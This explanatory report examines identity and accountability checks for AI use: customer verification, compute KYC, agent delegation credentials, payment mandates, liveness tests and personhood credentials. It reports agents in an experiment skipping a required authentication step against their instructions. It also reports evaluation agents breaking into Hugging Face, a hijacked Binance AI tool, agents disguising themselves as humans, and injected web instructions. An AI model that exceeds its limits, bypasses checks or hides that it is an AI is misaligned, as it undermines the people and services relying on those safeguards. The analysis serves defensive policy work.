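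It is less clear how much the Chinese developers gained. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of exchanges measures only how much text the developers collected, not how much that text improved their models. To measure the improvement directly, outsiders would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the results, but they don't have the data.

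### Models that need no account

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, where no company can check an ID, read the requests or close an account. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. The best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones.

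This makes it easy for a malicious user to switch if a slightly weaker model is good enough. In the earlier cost model, t is the price of the hardware plus whatever the user loses by working with less capable software, so stricter checks on closed models do not raise t. Careless users are less likely to switch, since someone who wants quick help with a work project will rarely set up a private server to avoid a verification screen.

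People can avoid an account check by using a downloadable model, and each new one can do roughly what closed models could do some months earlier. An account check can therefore protect only the most recent capabilities, and only for a while.

Evading the check can also shorten that period. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model distilled from Claude, people who never had a Claude account gain some of Claude's abilities without any check. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources. OpenAI had released that model for download, so Moonshot needed no account to distil it.

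### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Training a leading model still takes an enormous amount of computing power, and many developers rent it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify customers who rent more than a set amount. The government would set the threshold to cover only the most advanced AI development and adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim see an advantage over export controls on chips, because a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power or cut off access at any time, while a manufacturer can't easily take back a chip it has sold.

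The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024, under the title *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It would have required American cloud companies to:

- verify the identity of foreign customers, however small their orders, and record details such as their address, source of payment and internet addresses;
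- keep those records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used;
- make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar checks;
- report within 15 days if a foreign customer's order could be used to train a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks.

A presidential order from October 2023 gave an initial definition of "large". It covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ calculations, trained on a group of machines capable of 10²⁰ calculations per second. At full theoretical speed, those machines would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to do 10²⁶ calculations. In practice they run well below that speed, so the training would take several weeks.

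Neither scheme is in force. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the direct basis for the reports on AI training. The customer checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

With a high threshold, few customers would face the check, and their orders would be large enough to justify a careful review. But many kinds of misuse fall below it. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training a leading one. A developer willing to train more slowly could also split the work among several cloud companies, so a regulator would need to combine their reports. Distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing power of its own, which could keep the training run under the limit.

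Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for controlling chips, because a developer still needs advanced chips to collect and use millions of answers. Reuters, by contrast, stresses that distillation helps Chinese developers make up for the chips they can't buy. Both can be true, because distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs, but its chip supply still limits how much it can do with the answers.

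### What a check can still buy

Even a few months' delay can help in cybersecurity if defenders use the time. For example, if downloadable models are six months behind closed ones, a bank could use a closed model to find a flaw in its software in the first month and fix it within the next four, before attackers could find it with a downloadable model. If the repair took a year, the head start would help little. OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched trusted access. It expected many models with strong cyber abilities, some of them downloadable, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

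An identity check lets a company give a hospital's security team a model that analyses malware freely while keeping the ordinary safeguards for the public. Without a check, a company that worries about attackers has to restrict everybody. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government evaluators so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. Because the check expands these users' access, they have a reason to cooperate that a driver with an alcohol interlock doesn't have.

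Account records can also supply evidence. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Most of the evidence came from technical data, so Anthropic could identify the developers even though the accounts were fraudulent. The consequences were mainly bans and publicity. An employee of an American firm who misused Red Team Access under their own name would risk more, including their job and possibly prison.

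There is little data on whether verification reduces malicious misuse. Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of its cases, on distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Anthropic credits the models' built-in safeguards, and the report includes only notable cases that the company detected. A better test would compare rates of confirmed misuse between verified and unverified users of the same model with the same safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably do this with their own records.

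### Cost, privacy and exclusion

Verification takes time and money, which burdens small defenders most. A large bank already has the certificates and compliance staff, while a two-person testing firm has to collect qualifications, contracts and redacted reports. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is now causing longer waits. The companies can fairly reply that routine security work needs no approval. Anthropic also aims to process Defense Access applications in two days, and grants this access to qualified applicants who are still waiting for a higher tier.

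The privacy objection is stronger for security researchers than for most users, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic generally requires the programme's members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. These arrangements protect large customers better than individuals. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access has to accept both the ID check and the data retention.

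Some people can't pass the identity checks at all. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complains that OpenAI refused them access without giving a reason, even though a verification firm had confirmed that their driving licence was genuine. OpenAI says rejected applicants keep the access they already had. Secrecy about the checks also makes them harder to game. But an honest researcher who is refused may turn to a downloadable model, where no company will notice if they make a dangerous mistake. Anthropic's process is somewhat more forgiving, since people who fail its ID check can ask staff to review their case.

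Finally, a collection of passports and selfies is itself worth stealing. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* raises the concern that biometric data would be exposed if a verification partner was hacked, or auctioned off if it went bankrupt. Hacking is a realistic worry. According to Anthropic's September report, Russian-linked spies who used Claude stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic says that Persona, its verification partner, encrypts the images, may use them only for verification and fraud prevention, and keeps them off Anthropic's own systems. Encryption helps if someone steals a disk, but less if an intruder takes over the account of an employee who is allowed to view the images. Deleting the images soon after the check would limit the damage, but investigators would lose evidence they might need if a document later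 turned out to be false.

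## Linking an AI agent to an answerable person

After an AI company checks a customer's passport, the customer can send an AI agent to shops, banks and other websites that have not checked it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through accounts and tools, for example by logging in to an airline's website and booking a flight. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the airline needs to know who sent the agent.

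Websites often can't distinguish an agent from its user, because many agents log in with the user's own password or operate an ordinary browser. In a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South calls this impersonation and warns that it creates gaps in accountability (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025). An agent that connects through an API usually presents a token, but the token identifies a user or device only at that service. The agent may also give a name, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that any attacker can copy it.

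### From serial numbers to signed permission

Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each running instance of an AI system, roughly one for each chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as test results and past incidents. It would not normally name the user, although in high-stakes settings it could include a name that only the authorities can see.

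One example from Chan and colleagues is a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several others to make them, possibly through different AI companies. Each new agent gives the telephone service its ID, which links to the ID of the agent that created it. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could often trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also run the agents without IDs, unless the telephone service refused to connect them. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and think services should remain open to agents without IDs.

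An ID shows which agent is acting, but not that anyone gave it permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a delegation credential, a signed record that a person has authorised an agent to do certain things for a certain time. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or give a calendar app access to their airline bookings.

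Companies now sell checks of this kind under the name "know your agent" (KYA), modelled on "know your customer". The checks cover which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that vendors' products use incompatible credentials and that none covers every stage from an agent's registration to accountability for what it does. It also cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If five agents share a key, the key alone can't show which of them deleted a file.

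### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Priya wants an agent to buy running shoes for at most £120 by Friday. The following steps combine the credentials proposed by South and colleagues with a signed web request.

1. Priya logs in to an identity provider, such as the company behind her email account. The provider issues a signed token that represents her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
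3. She signs a delegation credential that refers to both tokens. It allows the agent to buy running shoes for up to £120 until midnight on Friday, and gives an address where a shop can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent finds a pair for £95. It sends the shop an order with the credential attached, and signs the order with its own secret key.
5. The shop checks both signatures, the expiry time, the price and whether the credential is still valid. If any check fails, the shop refuses the order.
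6. The shop takes the payment and keeps the order and the credential, so that in a dispute it can show what Priya authorised and which agent placed the order.

The agent's signature in step 4 prevents a thief who has copied the credential from using it with another agent. The fixed limit in step 3 still applies even if the AI model misinterprets Priya's instructions or follows malicious ones hidden on a web page. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too unreliable to be the only limit. They suggest that an AI model translate the user's wishes into fixed rules, which the user then reviews.

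The link to Priya is only as reliable as the identity check in step 1. South and colleagues let the credential rest on an email account, which a fraudster can open under a false name. A stronger check would help, but Priya could still be standing in for someone else.

The spending limit also depends on who enforces it. A dishonest shop could ignore it, and two shops that check the credential at the same moment might each find the full £120 unspent. The card issuer is better placed to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes reserving the money before authorising a payment, so that two orders can't use the same allowance.

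Even if everyone enforces the limit, the agent may buy the wrong thing. If a malicious web page steers it to a £95 pair of counterfeit shoes, every signature will be valid and the price will be within the limit.

None of these steps tests whether Priya is present when the agent places the order. OAuth 2.0 was designed to let a service keep its access while the user is offline. The credential links the agent to an accountable person and limits its spending, and a designer can add a presence check by making the agent ask for approval before it pays. South and colleagues suggest this for risky or unusual actions, but warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading them.

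The record in step 6 also reduces privacy, because an identity provider that handles every login can learn which shops Priya's agent visits. South and colleagues describe an alternative, verifiable credentials, in which the agent carries signed statements and reveals only the ones a shop needs. This is more private, but there is less ready-made software for tasks such as withdrawing permission.

### When the agent hires another agent

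Suppose the shoes come from abroad and Priya's agent hires a second agent, run by a customs broker, to pay the import duty. The customs office receives a payment from an agent that Priya has never heard of. To connect the payment to her, the office needs a record of both handovers, from Priya to her agent and from her agent to the broker's.

The usual principle is that permission may only shrink as agents pass it on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, makes this compulsory and requires systems to check the whole chain. Priya's agent could, for example, authorise the broker's agent to pay up to £15 in duty. But this rule alone doesn't limit total spending. If her agent gave ten helpers permission to spend £100 each, every helper would be within the £120 limit, yet together they could spend £1,000.

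*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a record that travels with the task. It starts with the person's signed authorisation, which expires after 24 hours by default and can limit the number of handovers. Each handover adds an entry whose signature covers all the earlier ones. If someone alters an entry in the middle, its signature and all later ones fail. But if someone removes only the newest entries, the shorter record still passes the check.

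A recipient can verify this record without contacting a server, which is useful where connections are poor. The tradeoff is that the design has no register of withdrawn permissions, so if Priya changed her mind, she would have to wait for hers to expire. In the first version, all signatures use the issuer's key, so a valid signature does not prove which agent made the entry. Dalugoda, who works for the technology company Helixar, also acknowledges that a manipulated agent could add a genuine entry with a misleading description of its task.

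*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype in which four participants handle a reimbursement request. Before an agent acts, ordinary software checks that the sender matches the caller named in the record, that the receiving agent is the intended recipient, and that the permission is the original one. If a mandatory check fails, the agent does not act on the request or forward it.

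These remain proposals and prototypes. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0 handled a single handover well but no technical standard covered the full process of delegation. Existing standards therefore come much closer to supporting Priya's shoe order than they do to supporting the customs payment.

### Payment mandates and signed requests

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed permissions called "mandates", which differ depending on whether the customer is present for the purchase. A customer who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A customer who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate can show the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. A bank could then apply stricter limits when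 the customer is absent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, is mainly meant to help shops distinguish shopping agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature. The protocol builds on signed web requests, a method that also works for agents that aren't shopping. In one version, Web Bot Auth, a website checks each request's signature against a registered public key.

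| Scheme | What it tells the website or shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Which registered sender made the request | Which customer the agent is working for |
| Visa's protocol | Whether this is an approved shopping agent | Whether the customer wanted this item |
| Google's intent mandate | What the customer allowed in advance | Whether the agent's choice is what the customer had in mind |
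| Google's cart mandate | That the customer approved this exact purchase | Whether the customer read it before approving |

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't prove an AI model is involved, because a simple script can use the same key. This matters little for accountability, since the key's owner can be asked to explain the request either way. *VET Your Agent* (2025) identifies a more serious weakness in existing agent credentials, which rely on the operator's honesty and don't tie the agent's declared configuration to what it does. An operator could register a restricted agent and then run a different one under the same credential.

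### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable labels and internet address ranges that websites could use to recognise them. Six used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked human. Twenty-one of the 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

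The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not tests, so it could have missed an agent that signed requests if its developer didn't mention it. It is also almost a year old. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, now has a programme for signed agents, so the number of agents that sign requests has probably risen.

ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies OpenAI, not the customer. A shop that wants the customer's name has to ask OpenAI, much as a police officer has to ask the FAA who owns a drone. OpenAI can then look up the account, but it may be stolen or registered in a stand-in's name.

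Some developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because websites may block agents that identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues report that Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that its assistants fetch content for users just as human assistants would. The comparison is fair for many errands, except that a shop can ask a human assistant for a name.

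### An experiment in which the models ran the check

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues let AI models manage an identity check themselves. In one test, two agents had to authenticate each other before one issued the other a new credential. In another, they had to do so before beginning a conversation between organisations. Separate software created and verified the signatures, but the models followed written instructions and decided when to take each step.

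In one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate itself. Both agents then agreed that a one-way check was enough and went on to issue the credential, against their instructions. The other failures did not compromise security. Some models misspelled a field in a credential, which invalidated its signature, and some waited indefinitely for data.

A single incident can't show how often such failures happen. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, are also old, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on how they built the system. But the incident is a good reason to use ordinary software for the mandatory steps, since a fixed program would have refused to continue. The researchers plan to move credential handling into such software. In Priya's case, the shop could let an AI model answer her agent's questions about sizes without letting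 it decide whether to skip a signature check.

### Britain's financial regulator

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, called for tougher AI rules as banking services began to use agents, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026)). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

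*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that do more than provide information. Such agents might move money, arrange loans or make investments, quickly and on a large scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others only as they develop. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

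The FCA can put pressure on a company if it can withdraw that company's permission to operate, as the California DMV can with driverless taxi companies. This could work well for a bank that offers its customers an agent, but it would be less effective against a fraudster who runs an agent at home and logs in with a victim's password.

### Hugging Face and Binance

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

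The agents belonged to OpenAI, a known, wealthy company within reach of American courts, but that didn't prevent the attack. A delegation credential probably wouldn't have prevented it either. A website can refuse visitors who lack permission, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in its software doesn't need permission. Stronger isolation around the evaluation might have stopped the agents by restricting what they could reach, regardless of who owned them. The prospect of a lawsuit can still give OpenAI a reason to build better isolation next time.

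Knowing who owned the agents was more useful after the attack. METR knew whose agents to investigate, and California had a defendant that could pay. Separate IDs could also have helped investigators work out what each agent did. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack, so it is closer to careless than to malicious misuse, although careless misuse was defined without anticipating agents that exceed their limits on their own.

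In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation that included hijacking one of the exchange's AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea.

A valid accountability link on that tool would have led to Binance, the victim. Another system that checked the tool's credentials would have found them genuine, just as the engine immobiliser accepted a stolen key. Narrow permissions could have helped more. A hijacker can't transfer money with a tool that can only read records, though the records might still help plan a theft. Tighter limits might not have prevented this theft, because the security executive Ori Segal has argued that the other steps needed no AI.

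After a hijacking, a log of the tool's instructions and actions can show when its behaviour changed and may help the owner prove that an outsider was in control. It won't necessarily identify the outsider. Even when investigators identify the people responsible, as the FBI says it has, a court may have no practical way to punish people a foreign state protects.

### Who should pay

A name helps a victim only if the law makes the named person pay. South and colleagues start with the law of agency, which governs one person acting for another. Under the doctrine of "apparent authority", a principal (the person who gives the authority) can be responsible for acts they did not authorise if an outsider reasonably believed they had. When a shop can check a credential, a mistaken belief of this kind is less likely to be reasonable. If Priya's credential allows spending up to £120 and the shop accepts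 an order for £400, the shop will find it harder to argue that it reasonably thought she had agreed.

It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues state that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, but existing law still covers some cases. South and colleagues describe a dispute in which Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its digital service. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, can also release a person from a mistake they made while dealing with an automated system if the system gave them no reasonable way to correct it.

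Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that making humans liable will not be enough. They consider "thin" identity essential. This links an AI's actions to a human and resembles know-your-customer (KYC) checks. But an owner may be unable to foresee or control everything a long-running agent does. They therefore also want "thick" identity, which separates AI agents into stable units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one and change its behaviour.

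One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate that traces back to the A-corp and its human owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. An AI manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

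The argument for thick identity is that AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that breaks the law could lose both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect its AI managers to supervise their subordinates carefully, and they expect badly run A-corps to go out of business. No A-corps exist yet to test these predictions, and Arbel and colleagues assume that AI systems can't easily get resources outside an A-corp, for example by stealing them.

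The certificate would work better for contracts than for attacks. A bank can refuse to lend to an AI that has no certificate, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have needed one to get in. If an attacking agent had no certificate, investigators would still have to find the A-corp behind it by other means.

Any scheme that relies on a named owner can also fail if that owner is a shell company. The *Global Shell Games* experiment found that shell companies could sometimes be bought without any identity documents. Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring an identifiable human owner, but that person may be a penniless stand-in or live in a country that won't enforce a judgment against them. A good accountability link makes the owner easier to catch, but the penalty remains small if the owner has nothing to lose.

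One response is to collect the money in advance. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) list owners who deny responsibility among the threats to agent identity systems, and propose tying collateral to an agent's actions before it acts. If Priya had put down a £500 deposit for her agent, a shop with a valid claim could collect from it without finding or suing her. Somebody would still have to decide which claims are valid. Deposits would also exclude some poorer users, and no realistic deposit would cover a loss like Binance's.

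Another option is to make the company that developed or runs the agent pay for the harm it causes, since the company is usually easier to find and has more money than its customers. Arbel and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to place more of the risk on developers. This would give companies a reason to limit what agents can do, including for customers whose identity they can't verify. But if a criminal runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no operating company to sue, and the developer may be abroad and have no control over how people use the model.

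## Proving that a live human is present online

Priya's delegation credential stays valid while she is asleep, so a shop that wants to know whether she is present when her agent pays needs a separate check. The common checks support four different claims.

| Claim | Usual method | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched this device | "User presence" test in a passkey | A thief who is holding the device |
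| The enrolled owner unlocked it | "User verification" in a passkey | A partner who knows the PIN |
| A live human is there | CAPTCHA, or a face check with a liveness test | A convincing fake, or a hired human |
| A unique human holds this credential | Proof of personhood | A holder who has left software running in their name |

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real, usually unique, human without necessarily naming them, but it does not show who is at the keyboard. A passkey can't show that a user is unique, because one person can own several devices.

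### Touching a device and unlocking it

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user's devices, and the website keeps the public one. At each login the website sends a random number, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature. A thief can't reuse an old signature because the number changes every time. A passkey also works only with the website it was created for, so a fake bank site can't use it to log in to the real bank.

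W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, defines two tests that a device can run before it signs a reply. The test of user presence typically requires only a touch of the device and gives a yes-or-no result. User verification requires a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint, to distinguish individual users. The signed reply contains a flag for each test.

Verification happens on the device, so the website never receives the fingerprint. Verification doesn't reveal the user's name either. Two verified logins are evidence that the same user performed both, but W3C notes that this "user" may be several people, since a family can enrol several fingerprints on one tablet or share its PIN. By default, a website requests verification only if the device supports it. A bank that relies on verification must require it and check the flag that shows it took place.

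The device itself reports both flags. The standard allows passkey software that runs on an ordinary computer, so an owner who controls that software could make it report a touch that never happened. Websites can ask for attestation, which is cryptographic proof of a device's properties, and accept only models they trust. Without attestation, the flags protect an owner from a remote thief much better than they protect a website from an owner who wants a machine to pass as a person.

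### Puzzles for machines

A CAPTCHA sets a task that people find easy and machines find hard, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain traffic lights. It became popular because it requires no account or identity document. But it works only while machines are bad at the task. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that their software solved 100% of the image challenges they tried in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, compared with 68% to 71% for earlier software. It needed about as many challenges to pass as a human did. They also found evidence that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, so the puzzle was only part of the test. AI models have become much more capable since then.

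A bot that can't solve a CAPTCHA can send it to a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) reports that this costs a fraction of a cent. At half a cent per puzzle, 10,000 new accounts would cost an attacker $50. A live human does solve each puzzle, but that person doesn't know what the bot will do next. CAPTCHAs may still discourage someone who writes a simple script without much thought, but they are no longer a serious obstacle to a malicious user with a small budget.

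### Faked faces

A face check compares a selfie or short video with the photo on an identity document or with a picture the user enrolled earlier. A liveness test then looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. Attackers can try to defeat it at two points:

- in a presentation attack, they show the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask;
- in an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed fake video directly to the software.

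The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes that pass. It depends on which fakes the tester tries, so a product that rejects every printed photo may still accept a good mask.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an independent evaluation that tested 82 programs from 45 developers on nine kinds of presentation attack. No program caught them all. The programs had to work from ordinary images, so products that use extra sensors, such as a phone's depth camera, may do better. Many vendors instead advertise a pass from iBeta, an American laboratory that tests products against the international standard for presentation attacks. A pass shows that the product resisted the fakes iBeta presented, but not that it resists injection, which the standard doesn't cover.

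The 2025 paper *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested detectors on deepfakes that people had encountered online in 2024. Open-source detectors did far worse on these than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts. These were general detectors, not liveness tests, but both have to recognise fakes that their developers have not seen.

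Liveness tests that ask the user to do something have also become weaker. NIST's guidance suggested that an operator on a video call could ask the applicant to move their head or answer questions, to rule out a recording. Adler and colleagues point out that AI avatars can increasingly imitate such actions. They suggest giving more weight to images with proof that a camera captured them directly, which would make injection harder. Such proof would not help against a genuine picture of a willing stand-in, and attackers can already buy photos of people holding up their passports.

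Figures from companies that sell identity checks are harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* describes a survey of 350 companies that PYMNTS ran with Trulioo, an identity verification firm. Of these companies, 58.6% said they struggled with bot fraud, although 96.3% were confident that they could detect harmful bots. Gaps in digital identity systems lost them an average of 3.1% of revenue, but this figure includes compliance failures and misidentification as well as fraud. The companies reported their own problems, and Trulioo benefits if those problems look large. The contrast between confidence and results is more informative than the loss figure, because a company that doesn't notice a fake has no reason to doubt its check.

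### Why the number of tries matters

A low false acceptance rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a check accepts 1% of fakes and that an attacker may try 200 times. Each attempt fails with a probability of 0.99, so all 200 fail with a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

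With a limit of three tries, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A limit can help more than a costly improvement to the check. If the developer halved the false acceptance rate to 0.5% but still allowed 200 tries, the attacker would succeed about 63% of the time.

W3C describes limits of this kind for passkeys. After too many failures in a row, the device should make the user wait exponentially longer for each new attempt, or switch off that method and offer another.

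A limit on tries works best when the attacker wants one particular account, such as Priya's. Someone who wants any new account can start again under a different name. With 100 stolen identities and three tries for each, the attacker gets 300 tries, which give a 95% chance of at least one success and yield about three accounts on average.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely exactly true. Using the same fake 200 times may produce 200 failures for the same reason, or a pass on every account if the fake is good. Likewise, an honest user whose face the software handles badly may fail every time. If a check wrongly rejected 5% of genuine attempts at random, only about one person in 8,000 would fail three times in a row. Because real failures can repeat for the same person, a strict limit on attempts needs to come with another way for people it locks out to prove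 they are present.

### One credential per person

A website could stop attackers from starting again with new accounts if it could count people instead of accounts. Adler and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations, propose personhood credentials for this purpose. Their design relies on their view that AI can't pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

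The credential has to meet two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one, and must make people renew it or prove themselves again from time to time. The holder's visits must also remain unlinkable, so that the issuer and the websites can't connect them even if they pool their records. A system could meet both requirements as follows:

1. Priya applies to an issuer, such as a government office, with evidence that required a step in the physical world, such as a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
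2. Her phone picks a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone puts the secret and the forum's name through a hash function. The result is her pseudonym there.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it comes from a certified secret without revealing which one.
5. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum refuses. On a dating site she has a different pseudonym, which nobody can match to the first.

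A forum that bans Priya can keep her out without learning her name. It could also allow each person a few accounts. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. If a forum accepted credentials from five issuers, a person could open at most five accounts, enough to keep a political account separate from a personal one but too few for a botnet.

Requiring proof of human presence makes the most difference against misuse that depends on volume. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator's public consultation on internet rules. If each credential had allowed only one comment, the campaign would have needed nearly 18 million people.

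A credential does much less to limit the harm that one account can do. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could open one verified dating profile and let an AI agent use it to deceive people. They argue that a scammer with one profile will be less successful than one with many, and that the site can ban the scammer permanently. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps the website tell whether the human is still there.

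Enrolment also has to include a physical check in person. If an issuer accepted a selfie and a photo of a passport over the internet, an attacker who could fool the face check could collect false credentials, which the cryptography would protect just as it protects genuine ones.

### World ID and its agents

The best-known working system is World ID, from a project formerly called Worldcoin that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to found. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, converts the iris pattern into a code and checks whether anyone has registered the same iris before. Users do not have to give a name or email address. The developer, Tools for Humanity, says the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes its own copy. Several computers compare the codes by multi-party computation, in which each works on fragments of the data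 and none has access to the whole.

In March 2026, World reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries (The Defiant, 2026, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). That is about 0.2% of the world's population. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up (Axios, 2026, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*). In April it released its upgraded protocol as open source, so that any app could use it for logins, and launched a separate World ID app. In October it began offering banks a combination of liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

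World released a test version of its agent tool, AgentKit, in March for developers with a verified World ID. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that World later opened it to individuals. A user links an agent to their World ID, and the agent can then prove at a website's checkpoint that a unique human is behind it.

Counting agents doesn't reveal how many people own them. The Defiant reports that the number of agents using one blockchain standard grew from 337 to nearly 130,000 in the first months of 2026. They could belong to 130,000 people or to a few dozen. If a restaurant could see that 50 agents trying to book its tables all had the same owner, it could limit that owner to one table.

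AgentKit does not work as a presence check, because the human behind an agent may be asleep when the agent makes a booking. It also does little to hold that person accountable. Adler and colleagues note that a person harmed by an agent can sue its owner only if the owner can be identified, and a personhood credential alone does not make that possible. A website can suspend the owner, which may be enough for restaurant no-shows but not for a large theft.

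### Humans for rent

A real person with a genuine credential can still be a stand-in. People already buy and sell accounts that have passed sign-up checks. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. The upper figure is about 27 times the lower one, so the estimate is better evidence that the trade exists than of its size.

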